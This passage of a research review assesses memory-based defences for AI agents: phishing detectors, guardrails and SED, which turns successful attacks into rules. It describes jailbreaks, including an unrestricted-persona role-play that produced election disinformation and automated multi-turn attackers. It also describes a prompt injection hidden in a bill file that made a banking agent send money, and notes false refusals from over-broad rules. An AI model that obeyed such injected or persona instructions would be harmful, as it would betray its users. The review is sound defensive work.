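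In those panels, different models judged the same item, whereas MemoPhishAgent's votes come from one system judging different pages. Different pages should make the errors less alike, but sharing a model and exemplars should make them more alike, so the correlation could be higher or lower than Kohli's. Chen and colleagues tested the memory by reversing individual stored verdicts rather than all the verdicts from one campaign, and voting corrects such scattered errors best. One remedy would be to group near-identical episodes and give each group a single vote.

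### A past case as a reason for caution

A past case can also change how readily the agent asks for help. *DeepResearchGuard* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail for deep-research agents, which break a question into steps, search the web and write a report. The guardrail checks the user's request, the research plan, the web sources and the finished report. It rates the severity of each item from 0 (safe) to 3, except for web sources, which it scores separately. It normally stops the work at severity 3, and rewrites the material and continues at 1 or 2. It also rates its own confidence from 0 to 1, and asks a person to confirm its judgment if the confidence is too low.

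Before each check, the guardrail looks up similar past cases. Normally it asks for help when its confidence is below 0.5. If a similar past case had a severity of 2 or more, or if the guardrail was unsure about it, the guardrail switches to a "cautious" mode and raises this threshold to 0.7. A request that it judges safe with a confidence of 0.62 would normally go through, but in cautious mode a person decides.

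The guardrail's reasoning effort stays at medium in cautious mode and rises to high only in "conservative" mode, where the limit is 0.8. Other warning signs trigger conservative mode: severity that rises from stage to stage, repeated high-severity events, a recent human intervention, or words on a high-risk list.

Under the mode rule, a past case can raise the limit but never lower it below 0.5. But the prompt also includes the past cases' categories and an instruction to stay consistent with earlier decisions, so a wrongly cleared case could still make the guardrail more likely to clear the next one.

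The extra caution may achieve little. People reviewed 5.4% to 11.4% of the 828 test cases, depending on the model, although Huang and colleagues elsewhere give a figure of about 21%. The reviewers overruled the guardrail only once or twice per run, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that it is usually right even when its confidence is low. But the check on user requests missed 33% to 45% of the risky ones and asked for help on at most 8 cases, so the guardrail's confidence must have been above the limit for most of these misses. A higher limit helps only if the guardrail's confidence is lower when it is wrong. The main ablation adds the four checks one at a time, so it does not show what memory contributes.

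### Cost, speed and wrong matches

| Use of the past case | Cost and speed | If the match is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the verdict | Keywords and a search, but no further investigation | The wrong verdict stands |
| Follow the method | A longer prompt, but fewer tool calls | The agent may look in the wrong place, but still examines the new page |
| Take more care | A full check, and sometimes a human review | A person reviews a case unnecessarily |

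Copying a verdict is the fastest option once a match exists, but the agent has to search memory for every page first. MemoPhishAgent took an average of 4.46 seconds per page, compared with 8 to 22 seconds for three other detectors that analyze page content. A version without memory was even faster, although it had to investigate every page, probably partly because it did not need to write keywords and search memory each time.

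More careful checking takes much longer. The full DeepResearchGuard system added about 5 to 7 minutes per query, and a human reviewer took just under a minute to check a source or a report. That delay may be acceptable for a report that already takes several minutes to produce, but a service that checks 60,000 web addresses a week could use such a system on only a small share of them.

The harm from a wrong match also depends on the agent's job. *LiSA* (2026) points out that a poorly chosen memory makes an answer worse in ordinary tasks, but in a guardrail, just one can leak private data or let an unsafe action through. For MemoPhishAgent, a vote that wrongly clears a page is a more serious error than one that wrongly flags it, because the outside service checks only flagged pages. A safer rule would let a full match flag a page but never clear one. This would lose much of the time saved,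 because about four-fifths of the pages in the social-media collection are harmless.

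## How much memory helps against recurring threats

Past cases help a detector only if attackers repeat themselves, and phishers save money by doing so. A phisher can buy or rent a phishing kit, a software package with ready-made pages, instead of building a fake website. SiliconANGLE's *Barracuda report finds phishing kits doubled in 2025* (2026) reports that 90% of the high-volume campaigns the security company Barracuda observed in 2025 used kits sold or rented as services. Barracuda sells protection against phishing, so it benefits from alarming figures, but academic studies also find a lot of repetition.

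### How phishing repeats

In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023. They found that 276 kits (21%) had a program structure identical to another kit's, and that 126 used the same set of files to keep out unwanted visitors. The 17 kits in the largest group of similar kits imitated banks such as Wells Fargo and Bank of America. They differed mainly in the messages shown to victims, a few added or missing pages, and the address that received the stolen data.

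Each kit can also produce many pages. Nahapetyan, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities*, matched 4,562 phishing addresses to 548 kit families, and a single Wells Fargo kit accounted for 1,073 of the addresses. This set somewhat overstates repetition because it excludes kits found at only one address. The researchers also grouped 434,050 pages into 11,377 clusters by the browser functions their scripts used. The average cluster had 48 pages and lasted 40 days, so a detector that recorded the first page correctly would often encounter near copies for weeks afterward.

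Some phishing page designs stay in use for years. In *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities*, Springer, Senkowski and colleagues (2026) traced one plain login form across 270 sites between March 2020 and October 2023, and saw it again in April 2026. The form usually named the targeted university but did not imitate its real login page. The researchers' own university received four waves of emails in under six months, with links to three domains. A list of known domains would have caught only the fourth wave, which reused the third wave's domain. An agent that compared the pages could have recognized the form from the second wave on.

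Other campaigns change over time. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *Beyond Isolated Phishing Emails*, studied 721 phishing emails that had passed two layers of commercial filtering at five organizations over 18 months. They linked emails that were similar enough on a combination of 17 features, including the text, the domains and the code of the linked page. The ten largest clusters contained 92.1% of the emails, and the longest lasted 481 days.

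The largest cluster had 291 emails spread over 460 days. Its first and last emails had a similarity of only 0.39, below the 0.82 needed for a direct link, and were linked only through a chain of emails in between. The researchers had no record of who sent the emails, so some chains may join unrelated campaigns. If this chain is a single campaign, an agent that kept adding cases could follow it as it changed, while one that stored only the first month's emails would eventually lose track of it.

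These studies group attacks by code, behaviour or appearance, whereas MemoPhishAgent compares keywords that describe a page's topic. The two methods should often match the same attacks, because 90% of the kits that Nahapetyan and colleagues identified imitated only one brand each. However, the agent can only compare a page that it can load. Among the kits that Ousat and colleagues examined, 600 blocked visitors from certain internet addresses, and 314 blocked addresses in one of Amazon's main cloud regions. A detector running in that region might receive an error page and have nothing to compare with its past cases.

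### The SocPhish tests

Chen and colleagues tested MemoPhishAgent on SocPhish, a collection of links they gathered from Instagram, TikTok, Twitter, Reddit and YouTube between December 2024 and May 2025. An outside security service checked each link, and three annotators then labelled it by majority vote. The annotators disagreed most over shopping and promotional pages on legitimate platforms. These pages copied a brand's look but had few obvious warning signs in their addresses. The final collection has 2,765 links, of which 516 are phishing.

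The researchers compared the full system with four alternatives. The first had the same five tools but no memory. The second was a single prompt containing the page's text and screenshot, with no tools or memory. The third used the tools in a fixed order, also without memory. The fourth replaced the episodes with a knowledge base of known phishing domains and page text.

| Version | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Phishing share implied by these figures |
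|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.914 | 0.926 | 0.966 | 22% |
| Five tools, no memory | 0.637 | 0.916 | 0.801 | 47% |
| Single prompt | 0.711 | 0.970 | 0.847 | 49% |
| Fixed order of tools | 0.810 | 0.590 | 0.635 | 48% |
| Knowledge base | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 47% |

Memory raised recall by almost 28 percentage points. On 516 phishing pages, that would reduce the number missed from about 187 to 44. The figures with and without memory are averages over five runs, and the standard deviation of recall between runs was less than two points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

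Removing memory also reduced recall more than removing any one tool did. Recall was 0.728 without the tool that reads the page's text and 0.760 without web search. Removing the tool that follows links barely changed recall but reduced precision to 0.733.

### Problems with the comparison

The last column of the table is a check on the published figures. Precision, recall and accuracy together determine what share of the test pages were phishing. For every 100 phishing pages, the version without memory missed 36.3 and, given its precision, raised 5.9 false alarms, which makes 42.2 errors. Its accuracy of 0.801 means 19.9 errors per 100 test pages, so about 47% of the test pages must have been phishing (19.9 / 42.2 = 0.47).

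The same calculation gives a share of phishing pages of 22% for the full system, close to the true share in SocPhish, 18.7%. It gives nearly 50% for every alternative in the table and 50% to 56% for the five versions with one tool removed. The variation between runs is much too small to explain the difference. Chen and colleagues most likely tested the full system on all of SocPhish and the alternatives on a sample with about equal numbers of phishing and harmless pages.

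If so, the accuracy figures are not comparable. At the true share of phishing, the version without memory would have an accuracy of about 0.89, which would halve the apparent gain. Its precision would drop to about 0.74. Memory would also have reduced false alarms from about 5% of harmless pages to 2%, which the published precision figures do not show.

Recall is the safer comparison because it depends only on the phishing pages, though a different sample could contain easier or harder ones. The F1 mismatch noted earlier for the full system also appears in the version without memory. Its precision and recall give an F1 of 0.751, but the paper reports 0.761.

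The version without memory is also a weak baseline. It found 64% of the phishing pages, while a single prompt given the same text and screenshot found 71%, even though the agent could also follow links. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the extra tools made recall worse. The full system gains 20 points over the single prompt, compared with 28 over the version without memory, and part of that 20-point gain comes from the tools.

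A newer model could reduce the gain from memory further. The tools that inspect screenshots and images used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024. If a current model found 90% of phishing pages without memory, memory could add at most 10 percentage points.

### Episodes against a list of known pages

Defenders already keep lists of known phishing sites, so an episodic memory is useful only if it outperforms those lists. The knowledge base raised recall from 0.637 to 0.792.

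In the same test, episodic memory scored 0.902, slightly below its main result. A plain lookup therefore produced nearly three-fifths of the improvement without any record of how the agent had investigated earlier pages.

The rest of the improvement is harder to attribute to one cause because the two memories differed in several ways. The knowledge base also drew on an outside database instead of the agent's own cases, and it caused more false alarms. One likely reason for the false alarms is that SocPhish includes phishing pages on shared platforms such as Google Sites, where one domain hosts both harmful and harmless pages.

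The knowledge base was also slow, taking 49.66 seconds per page compared with 4.46 for the full system. Chen and colleagues attribute this to repeated page downloads, so a better implementation might remove much of the difference.

### Where the gain comes from

Chen and colleagues measured performance separately for each of MemoPhishAgent's three branches. When all the nearest episodes matched and the agent took a vote, it was almost perfect. With partial matches, precision was high but recall fell. The researchers suggest that the agent became too conservative and missed some variants. With no match, it performed about as well as the agent without memory.

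This pattern fits the idea that memory helps mainly with repeats, but does not prove it. Pages with many close neighbours are probably easier even without memory, since a common lure tends to have familiar warning signs. Separating the two effects would require running the version without memory on the pages that went to a vote, and the researchers do not report such a test.

They also do not report how many pages took each branch, but the overall scores allow a rough estimate. If the vote found 98% of phishing pages and the other branches found 64%, the same as the agent without memory, then about four-fifths of the phishing pages must have gone to a vote to give an overall recall of 0.914. On these assumptions, most of the phishing pages in SocPhish had several closely similar pages already in the store. Memory would help less on a stream with fewer repeats.

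The vote's near-perfect accuracy is puzzling because it requires stored verdicts much more accurate than those of the agent without memory. That agent recognized 63.7% of phishing pages. A vote among five such verdicts would be right about 74% of the time, even if their errors were independent, and a vote among nine, the most that the researchers tried, would be right 81% of the time.

Early examples may have improved later verdicts, although the low recall with partial matches is evidence against this. Another possibility is that the store began with cases that people had checked, as it did in the researchers' separate test of wrong memories. If so, part of the gain came from human labels, and a detector that started with an empty store would not get the same benefit.

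### How many episodes the agent needs

A store that grows by thousands of cases a week eventually needs pruning. Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting the least recently used episodes after every 50 pages:

| Share deleted each time | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.926 |
| 20% | 0.909 | 0.923 |
| 40% | 0.902 | 0.919 |
| 60% | 0.893 | 0.913 |

Even the heaviest pruning, which deleted 60% of stored episodes every 50 pages, lowered recall by only about two points, or 11 of 516 phishing pages. If the agent adds one episode per page, the store settles at 33 episodes after each deletion and grows to 83 before the next. The agent thus kept nearly all of its recall with a few dozen episodes, when it could have stored more than 2,700.

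If phishing is as common among those few dozen episodes as in SocPhish overall, only about 6 to 16 of them would be phishing cases. The number may be higher, since the rule keeps episodes that the agent uses often. Still, a vote requires three to nine matches, depending on the setting, which is a lot to find in such a small store.

Either a handful of lures made up most of the phishing at any one time, in which case a small memory store could cover most current attacks, or the similarity threshold was low enough to match pages that shared only a broad topic. In the second case, the votes would be unreliable, because a harmless page on a popular topic could match several scams. The paper publishes neither the matched pages nor the number of distinct campaigns among them, either of which would settle the question. It also does not score repeats of old campaigns separately from new ones.

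Deleting the least recently used cases suits campaigns that change gradually, like the largest one that Boulila and colleagues traced, because recent versions are the best guide to the next one. It suits seasonal lures less well. SocPhish covers only six months, too short to test what happens when those lures return.

### Other tests of the same system

Chen and colleagues also tested the full MemoPhishAgent on two public collections, where its recall was 0.986 on TR-OP and 0.936 on DynaPD. URLTran, a trained classifier that reads only the web address and has no episodic memory, had recall of 0.977 and 0.979, with much better precision on both. URLTran's recall fell to 0.804 on SocPhish, where shortened links and shared platforms hide the clues it depends on. The researchers did not run MemoPhishAgent without memory on the public collections, so these results do not measure what memory contributes.

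In another test, Chen and colleagues added text to the screenshots of some phishing pages in a sample of 500 links, stating that the page was a platform's official website. The full system's recall fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, while a competing detector's fell from 0.80 to 0.52. They partly credit the vote among past cases. That is plausible, because a vote doesn't rely on the new screenshot alone, but they didn't test a version without memory for comparison.

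The accuracy figures from this test are also odd. Reported accuracy fell ten points, from 0.96 to 0.86, but the researchers altered only phishing pages, so the two-point fall in recall should have lowered accuracy by at most two points.

Most smaller changes made little difference. Rewording the tools' prompts changed recall by no more than half a point. Giving the agent plain text without headings or links lowered recall to 0.868, still far above the result without memory.

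### In production

MemoPhishAgent checks about 60,000 links each week. At 4.46 seconds per page, this takes about 74 hours, so a single copy checking one link at a time could keep up. The researchers measured that speed on a local machine, and the production system may be faster or slower.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues give the production system's recall as 91.44%. This exactly matches the SocPhish result, so it is almost certainly not a separate measurement. Recall would be very hard to measure in production because nobody checks the pages the system clears, but a team could estimate how many phishing pages the system misses by having people check a random sample of those pages.

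The abstract also describes memory as adding no computational overhead, but the version without memory was faster. The paper doesn't report that version's running time, so the size of the overhead is unknown. For a system that prioritizes recall, a few extra seconds per page would be worth the reported gain.

### Two other systems with episodic memory

There is less evidence from other systems. *A Lightweight Agentic AI Framework with DeepSeek-R1 for Adaptive Phishing URL Detection* (Gaurav, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in which a tiny classifier with 9,662 parameters decides whether a web address is phishing. The classifier uses 30 features of the address and its page, such as the state of the security certificate. SHAP then estimates how much each feature contributed to the decision, and the system retrieves past cases with a similar pattern of contributions. The language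 model DeepSeek-R1 then writes an explanation and a recommendation for the user.

This search matches pages by the reasons for their verdicts rather than by topic. Two pages about different products would match if the classifier flagged both for a bad certificate and suspicious links. In one published example, the nearest past case was a phishing page at a distance of 0.012, while the third nearest was a harmless page at 1.340. The model correctly treated the harmless page as irrelevant.

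However, the detector's 95.6% accuracy does not measure the value of memory, because classification finishes before the search begins. Gaurav and colleagues did not test whether the retrieved cases made the explanations more accurate or more useful to people. Their data set also dates from 2012, long before most of the kits and campaigns described above.

A robot-planning study comes closer to testing memory, though its threats are accidents rather than attacks. Zhao, Du and An (2026), in *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, gave a language model control of a wheeled robot and stored commands that had led to harm, along with the scene, the harm and the time. When a new command resembles a stored one, the system blocks it and asks the model for another plan. In their example, a command to push a glass vase matched an earlier breakage with a similarity of 0.91, and the robot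 drove around the vase instead.

| Version | Safety rate | Task success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed safety rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Memory | 94% | 97% | 3% |

The comparison with fixed rules is more informative, since almost any safeguard should beat none. The robot was safer with memory than with fixed rules and blocked fewer harmless commands, which suggests that specific past accidents were a better guide than rules written in advance. But the test had only 50 scenarios, so the 16-point gap amounts to eight scenarios, and a better set of rules might have closed it. Zhao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

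Zhao and colleagues started the memory with ten violations but do not report how closely the 50 scenarios resembled them. If most were variations on the same accidents, the result is about recurring hazards, much like the votes in MemoPhishAgent. The memory also held 12 general rules, such as blocking any command to push a fragile object, which the system condensed from 78 episodes over 200 interactions. The researchers tested the episodes and rules only in combination, so the improvement could have come from either.

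## Turning past cases into general rules

A record of one gift-card scam can help an agent recognize the next one. But it may be no use against a parcel scam that works the same way, because a search by topic can miss the gift-card case. Even if the search finds the case, the agent has to work out which parts of the gift-card investigation apply to parcels.

An agent can make the lesson easier to reuse by writing a distilled rule, a general instruction drawn from one or more cases. Monday's case might produce the rule "If a page makes an offer but has no form, follow its main button. If the button leads to a request for an email password, call the page malicious." This rule covers gift cards, parcels and fake job offers.

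The rule also covers an honest shop that lets customers sign in through their email provider. Monday's episode included the second page's address, which did not belong to any email provider, but the rule omits this detail and would therefore flag the honest shop. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes the general requirement that a lesson should drop incidental names and actions but keep the assumptions under which the cases support it. An agent can seldom tell from a single case which details are incidental.

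*From Storage to Experience* (2026) lists two levels of abstraction deeper than rules in ordinary language: procedures without explanations, and patterns trained into the model's weights. The security systems below mostly keep their lessons in ordinary language.

### Lessons from successes and failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory of lessons for agents that browse websites and repair software. After each task, a language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded. It then extracts lessons, which are strategies if the agent succeeded and mistakes to avoid if it failed. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation, and leaves out the details of the original task. The system stores the lessons and, when a new task arrives, retrieves those from the most similar past tasks.

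On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 40.5% of the time without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. It succeeded 42.1% of the time with a memory of raw trajectories and 44.1% with a memory of reusable workflows.

Both of those alternatives learned only from successes, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank with successes alone on the shopping tasks. It scored 46.5%, compared with 49.7% when it also learned from failures. Adding failures to the workflow memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because a failed procedure is a poor example to copy. A written lesson can record that the procedure failed and why. This matters for security, where the most informative cases are often attacks that got through.

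The judge was right only 72.7% of the time. In simulations, success rates were similar for any judge accuracy between 70% and 90%. But these were shopping tasks, where a wrong lesson does less harm than it would in a guardrail.

### Conflicting evidence on rules and raw cases

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested whether memories carry over to different kinds of work. They gave a coding agent memories from every benchmark except the one it was working on, in four formats. The published scores imply 491 tasks in total, and the agent had three attempts at each:

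| Memory | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 257 |
| Logs of commands and results | 262 |
| Workflows | 264 |
| Summaries | 268 |
| General insights | 275 |

More abstract memories helped more, but even the best format added only 18 tasks. Logs could do harm, as in one case where the agent followed an old log too closely and ran commands that didn't fit the new task. The insights mostly passed on working habits, such as testing a change before submitting it. This general advice also sometimes misled the agent, for example when a superficial check made it too confident.

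Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, reached a less favourable result. They gave GPT-5.4 a stream of visual puzzles and had it update its written lessons after each one. Its accuracy after 400 steps depended on how it kept its memory:

| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lessons that the model rewrites at each step | 43.2% |
| New lessons only, with no rewriting and no view of the old ones | 70.0% |
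| Raw trajectories | 76.6% |

Another test used 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. Its average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting, even though the lessons came from correct solutions.

Zhang and colleagues found three causes: the model grouped puzzles that had little in common, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted its lessons too closely to the examples when these were all alike. With these overfitted lessons, it could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A phishing-detection agent that had seen only gift-card scams could similarly write a rule about gift cards when it needed one about phishing in general.

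Two differences probably explain much of the conflict. Kim and colleagues used memories from other benchmarks, whose details seldom matched the new task, while the puzzles came from a few recurring families, so old details were useful. In addition, ReasoningBank adds lessons without rewriting old ones, an approach that did much less damage in the puzzle tests than rewriting did. This suggests using raw cases when a new task closely resembles a past one, using rules when the resemblance is weaker, and keeping the cases after writing the rules.

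### Self-Evolving Defense

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe SED, a system that turns each successful attack on an agent into rules for handling later requests, without changing the model's weights. It covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and insecure code.

They state the goal formally. For a stream of T requests, let y_t be 1 if the agent does harm on request t and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimize

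(1/T) Σ y_t

while keeping the agent's average success on its tasks at or above (1 − δ)U₀. Here U₀ is the success rate of the undefended agent when nobody attacks it, and δ is the largest loss the operator will accept.

SED handles each request in six steps:

1. It retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent carries out the request or refuses it.
3. A judge, which is a language model, reads the whole trajectory and decides whether the agent did something harmful.
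4. If so, SED stores the trajectory with the judge's diagnosis. It stores nothing about harmless or refused requests.
5. A language model writes up to three rules that would have prevented the failure.
6. SED adds these to a tree, with general rules above specific ones.

SED writes the new rules after the harm has happened, so they can help only with later requests. An operator can also load rules based on known attacks before the agent starts work.

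Each rule p = (n, d, σ, D, R, h) consists of a name, a description of the weakness, a scope that limits where the rule applies, a set of signs to look for, a set of responses, and a note on how the original failure caused harm. The scope and signs are meant to preserve the conditions that were lost in the gift-card rule above.

### One failure in the loop

Le and colleagues report a failure from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A user asked for a persuasive text claiming that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, and framed the request as a role-play in which the model had no restrictions. SED retrieved no rules, and the agent wrote the text.

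The judge labelled the trajectory harmful. In its diagnosis, it identified the role-play as the cause, described the resulting disinformation, and listed characteristic phrases. SED stored all of this as an episode.

The library has a matching rule named "developer-mode-roleplay-jailbreak". It covers any request that tells the assistant to ignore its guidelines, take on an unrestricted persona and produce something it would normally refuse. The signs include a persona with no content limits and an explicit instruction to override safety rules. Under the rule, the assistant should refuse the role-play but still help with any harmless task inside it. The election appears only in the note on harm, so the rule can apply to the same trick on any subject.

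SED later retrieved this rule 303 times and counted 289 of those uses (95.4%) as successes. That rate overstates the rule's effect, because the undefended agent already resisted about 74% of HarmBench requests.

In a second published episode, SED retrieved one rule, but the agent still complied with a request to write a one-sided article about the Syrian civil war. The judge labelled this as disinformation too.

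### How the tree grows

To place a new rule, SED finds the five names in the tree most similar to the rule's name. If the best match has a similarity below 0.55, the rule starts a new branch. Otherwise, a language model chooses whether to merge the rule into an existing one, put it above a narrower rule, start a new branch anyway, or file it with related rules and write a parent that covers them all.

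In an invented example, a second attack uses a fictional film script instead of an unrestricted persona. SED might group the two rules under a parent rule such as "a fictional setting does not make harmful content acceptable". If a third attack used a fictional school lesson, neither specific rule would fit, but the parent rule would.

Updating the tree involves the kind of rewriting that damaged memory in the puzzle tests. SED limits the damage by leaving a parent unchanged if it already covers the new rule and by keeping the original episodes. Its libraries were also small. The HarmBench library held 17 episodes and 12 rules, and the largest, for an office-workflow agent, held 234 episodes and 33 rules. Le and colleagues did not test whether the tree stays accurate after thousands of failures.

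### Finding the right rules

SED ranks the rules by the cosine similarity between the request and each rule's full text. It works down the ranking until it has three rules, of which at most two can share a parent. It then adds the nearest parent of each.

Suppose the four best matches are A1, A2 and A3 from one family and B1 from another. SED takes A1 and A2, skips A3 and takes B1. It then adds the parents of both families, so the agent receives five rules. The HarmBench library has only 12 rules, so a single request could retrieve a large part of it. This makes retrieval much easier than in a library of thousands.

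This search is weak against prompt injection because it compares rules with the user's request, while the attack is in material that the agent reads later. In one published case, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains a fake user message requesting a money transfer. The undefended agent sent $50. With SED, the agent identified the message as an attack, ignored it and asked whom to pay. The request to pay a bill gave no sign of an attack, so SED had to find a useful rule without that clue, which is more likely to work when the library is small.

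### What the rules add to the stored cases

Le and colleagues added the parts of the memory one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming are automated attackers that revise their requests after each failure, and X-Teaming does so over several turns of conversation. RedCode tests whether a coding agent will run risky code. The figures are attack success rates:

| Memory | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
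|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Stored episodes | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| With rules | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| With rules in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Stored episodes alone produced 70% of the total reduction for AutoDAN-Turbo, 72% for X-Teaming and 83% for RedCode. The rules and the tree then stopped 56% to 60% of the remaining attacks. That is a substantial gain, but the stored episodes contributed more than the system's emphasis on rules suggests.

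The researchers argue that the later gains come from better structure, not a longer prompt, because one rule can replace many stored attacks. That is reasonable, but the version with stored episodes may have been weaker than necessary. It recalled the turns in which past attacks had succeeded, but not the judge's diagnosis of them. In the AgentAuditor tests, similar cases helped little without written reasoning, so adding the diagnosis to each episode might have narrowed the gap with the rule-based version.

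The ablation also leaves out harmless requests, so the table cannot show whether each step made the agent more discerning or only more cautious.

### Results on stronger models

The other two models were harder to attack in the first place, which left less to gain:

| Agent and attack | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
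| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SafeHarbor was the best other defence in every row but the first. Like SED, it retrieves safety rules from a tree, but its library stays fixed during use. On Kimi K3 it came within two to four percentage points of SED, so rules prepared in advance could provide most of the benefit there. SED's learning made the biggest difference on the weakest model. The paper's abstract reports a fourfold advantage over other defences for X-Teaming, but this applies only to DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

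Le and colleagues also ran eight tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with attacks that did not adapt to the defence:

| Test | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 31.4% | 17.6% | 2.1% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 25.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench, prepared jailbreaks | 25.6% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| RedCode (risky code) | 95.6% | 49.3% | 11.3% |
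| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with several steps) | 42.6% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| FCV (working software repairs that leak information) | 19.2% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 49.0% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn (prompt injection) | 33.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |

SED did best in six of the eight tests. The strongest competitor varied between tests, and a defence that did well on one type of attack often did badly on another. DRIFT, which isolates injected instructions, was the closest competitor on AgentDojo but left RedCode at 91.1%. SED's method of learning from failures thus worked against several kinds of attack, although it built a separate library for each benchmark.

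### A frozen library and a growing one

To test whether the rules generalise, Le and colleagues ran X-Teaming against a GLM-5.2 agent and froze one copy of the library after the first 100 harmful requests. If the rules only recorded particular attacks, the frozen copy would soon stop helping. Over the whole stream, attacks succeeded on 23.4% of requests without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen library (a 43% reduction) and 9.4% with a library that kept growing (a 60% reduction).

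The percentages match 75, 43 and 30 successes on HarmBench's 320 requests. Most of the benefit therefore came from rules that SED wrote early, which is good evidence that the rules apply beyond the requests that produced them. But the attacker stayed the same throughout, so the later requests differed from the earlier ones more in subject than in method.

Continued growth prevented 13 more successes, a small number for a single run. The undefended agent's rate was 23.4% here but 15.6% in the main tests. The researchers attribute the difference in rates to how they counted, but chance may also have contributed to the gap between the two libraries.

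### Failures before the library fills

SED starts with no rules, so the first attacks face an almost undefended agent. The researchers tracked AutoDAN-Turbo across 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without a defence, it succeeded on 98, and half of those needed no more than three attempts. With SED, it succeeded on 10, after a median of 11.5 attempts. The earliest requests got through while the memory was empty, and only a few isolated requests got through later.

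A company that installs SED with an empty library would thus suffer much of the harm at the start, which the average success rate does not show. The claim that SED blocks 90% of jailbreaks also rests on a favourable sample, in which 10 of 100 succeeded, compared with 17.8% in the full test.

### The cost to harmless tasks

In several tests, SED did not make the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 89.7% of tasks with or without SED when nobody attacked it. Under attack, SED raised the agent's success rate on the user's tasks from 44.4% to 87.9%, because the agent no longer followed the attacker's instructions.

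The drawbacks appeared on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The researchers froze a library that SED had built from a benchmark's harmful requests, then tested it on that benchmark's harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, the false refusal rate rose from 2.4% to 4.0% (6 to 10 of 250 requests). On AgentHarm, it rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the task score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%.

The AgentHarm score fell further, to 63.1%, when SED kept learning during the harmless tasks. Some of these tasks had a legitimate goal but included suspicious steps, such as paying an investigator through a hidden web service. The judge classified these tasks as harmful, SED wrote rules against them, and those rules then blocked similar tasks.

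This kind of mistake is hard to correct because SED stores harmful episodes but not wrongly refused requests, so it has no record of cases where a rule was too broad. The instructions that accompany the rules provide some protection by telling the agent to apply a rule only within its scope, and not to refuse merely because a request uses fiction or sounds urgent.

SED adds little overhead while the agent works. In a test with coding tasks, the agent used fewer tokens than it did without a defence, because it refused harmful tasks early. SED learns separately, and the judge must read every finished trajectory. In that test, the judge read 1,424 trajectories and found 96 harmful, from which SED produced 23 rules.

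### Limits of learning from failure

An agent can only derive a rule from an attack that has already succeeded once. That first success does little harm if the agent writes a piece of disinformation that nobody reads, but it may do unacceptable harm if the agent sends money or deletes customer records. Loading rules in advance reduces this problem only for known attacks.

SED also depends on the judge to detect the failure. In these tests, the judge was the same base model as the agent, called separately. A model that fails to detect the harm in a request when answering may also miss it when judging, and then SED writes no rule. The judge does have the advantage of access to the whole trajectory, including what the agent eventually did.

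Le and colleagues compared SED with GuardAgent, which used the same base model to check each action against fixed instructions. Against GuardAgent, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 87.8% of the time and X-Teaming 47.4%, so the base model alone does not explain SED's results. But the researchers do not report how many harmful trajectories the judge missed or how a stronger judge would change the outcome.

An agent can comply with an attack even when it has a relevant rule. In one test, the agent sent customer feedback to an attacker although SED had given it a rule that applied. In another, it said it could not provide what the attacker wanted but then provided most of it.

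Finally, the memory was empty at the start of each benchmark. The researchers describe SED as preserving security knowledge that transfers between kinds of threat, but they did not test whether rules learned from jailbreaks help against prompt injection, or whether rules from one prompt-injection benchmark help on another. Their results show only that the learning method works in many settings.

### Learning before an attack

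Two earlier systems avoid waiting for a successful attack on the agent they protect:

| System | What it learns from | What it stores | When it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SED | Successful attacks on the agent itself | Rules with a scope, signs and responses | After each failure |
| ALRPHFS | Labelled harmful trajectories and simulated attacks | Short descriptions of risks | Before deployment |
| AGrail | General safety criteria and the agent's planned actions | Checks for each type of action | While the agent works |

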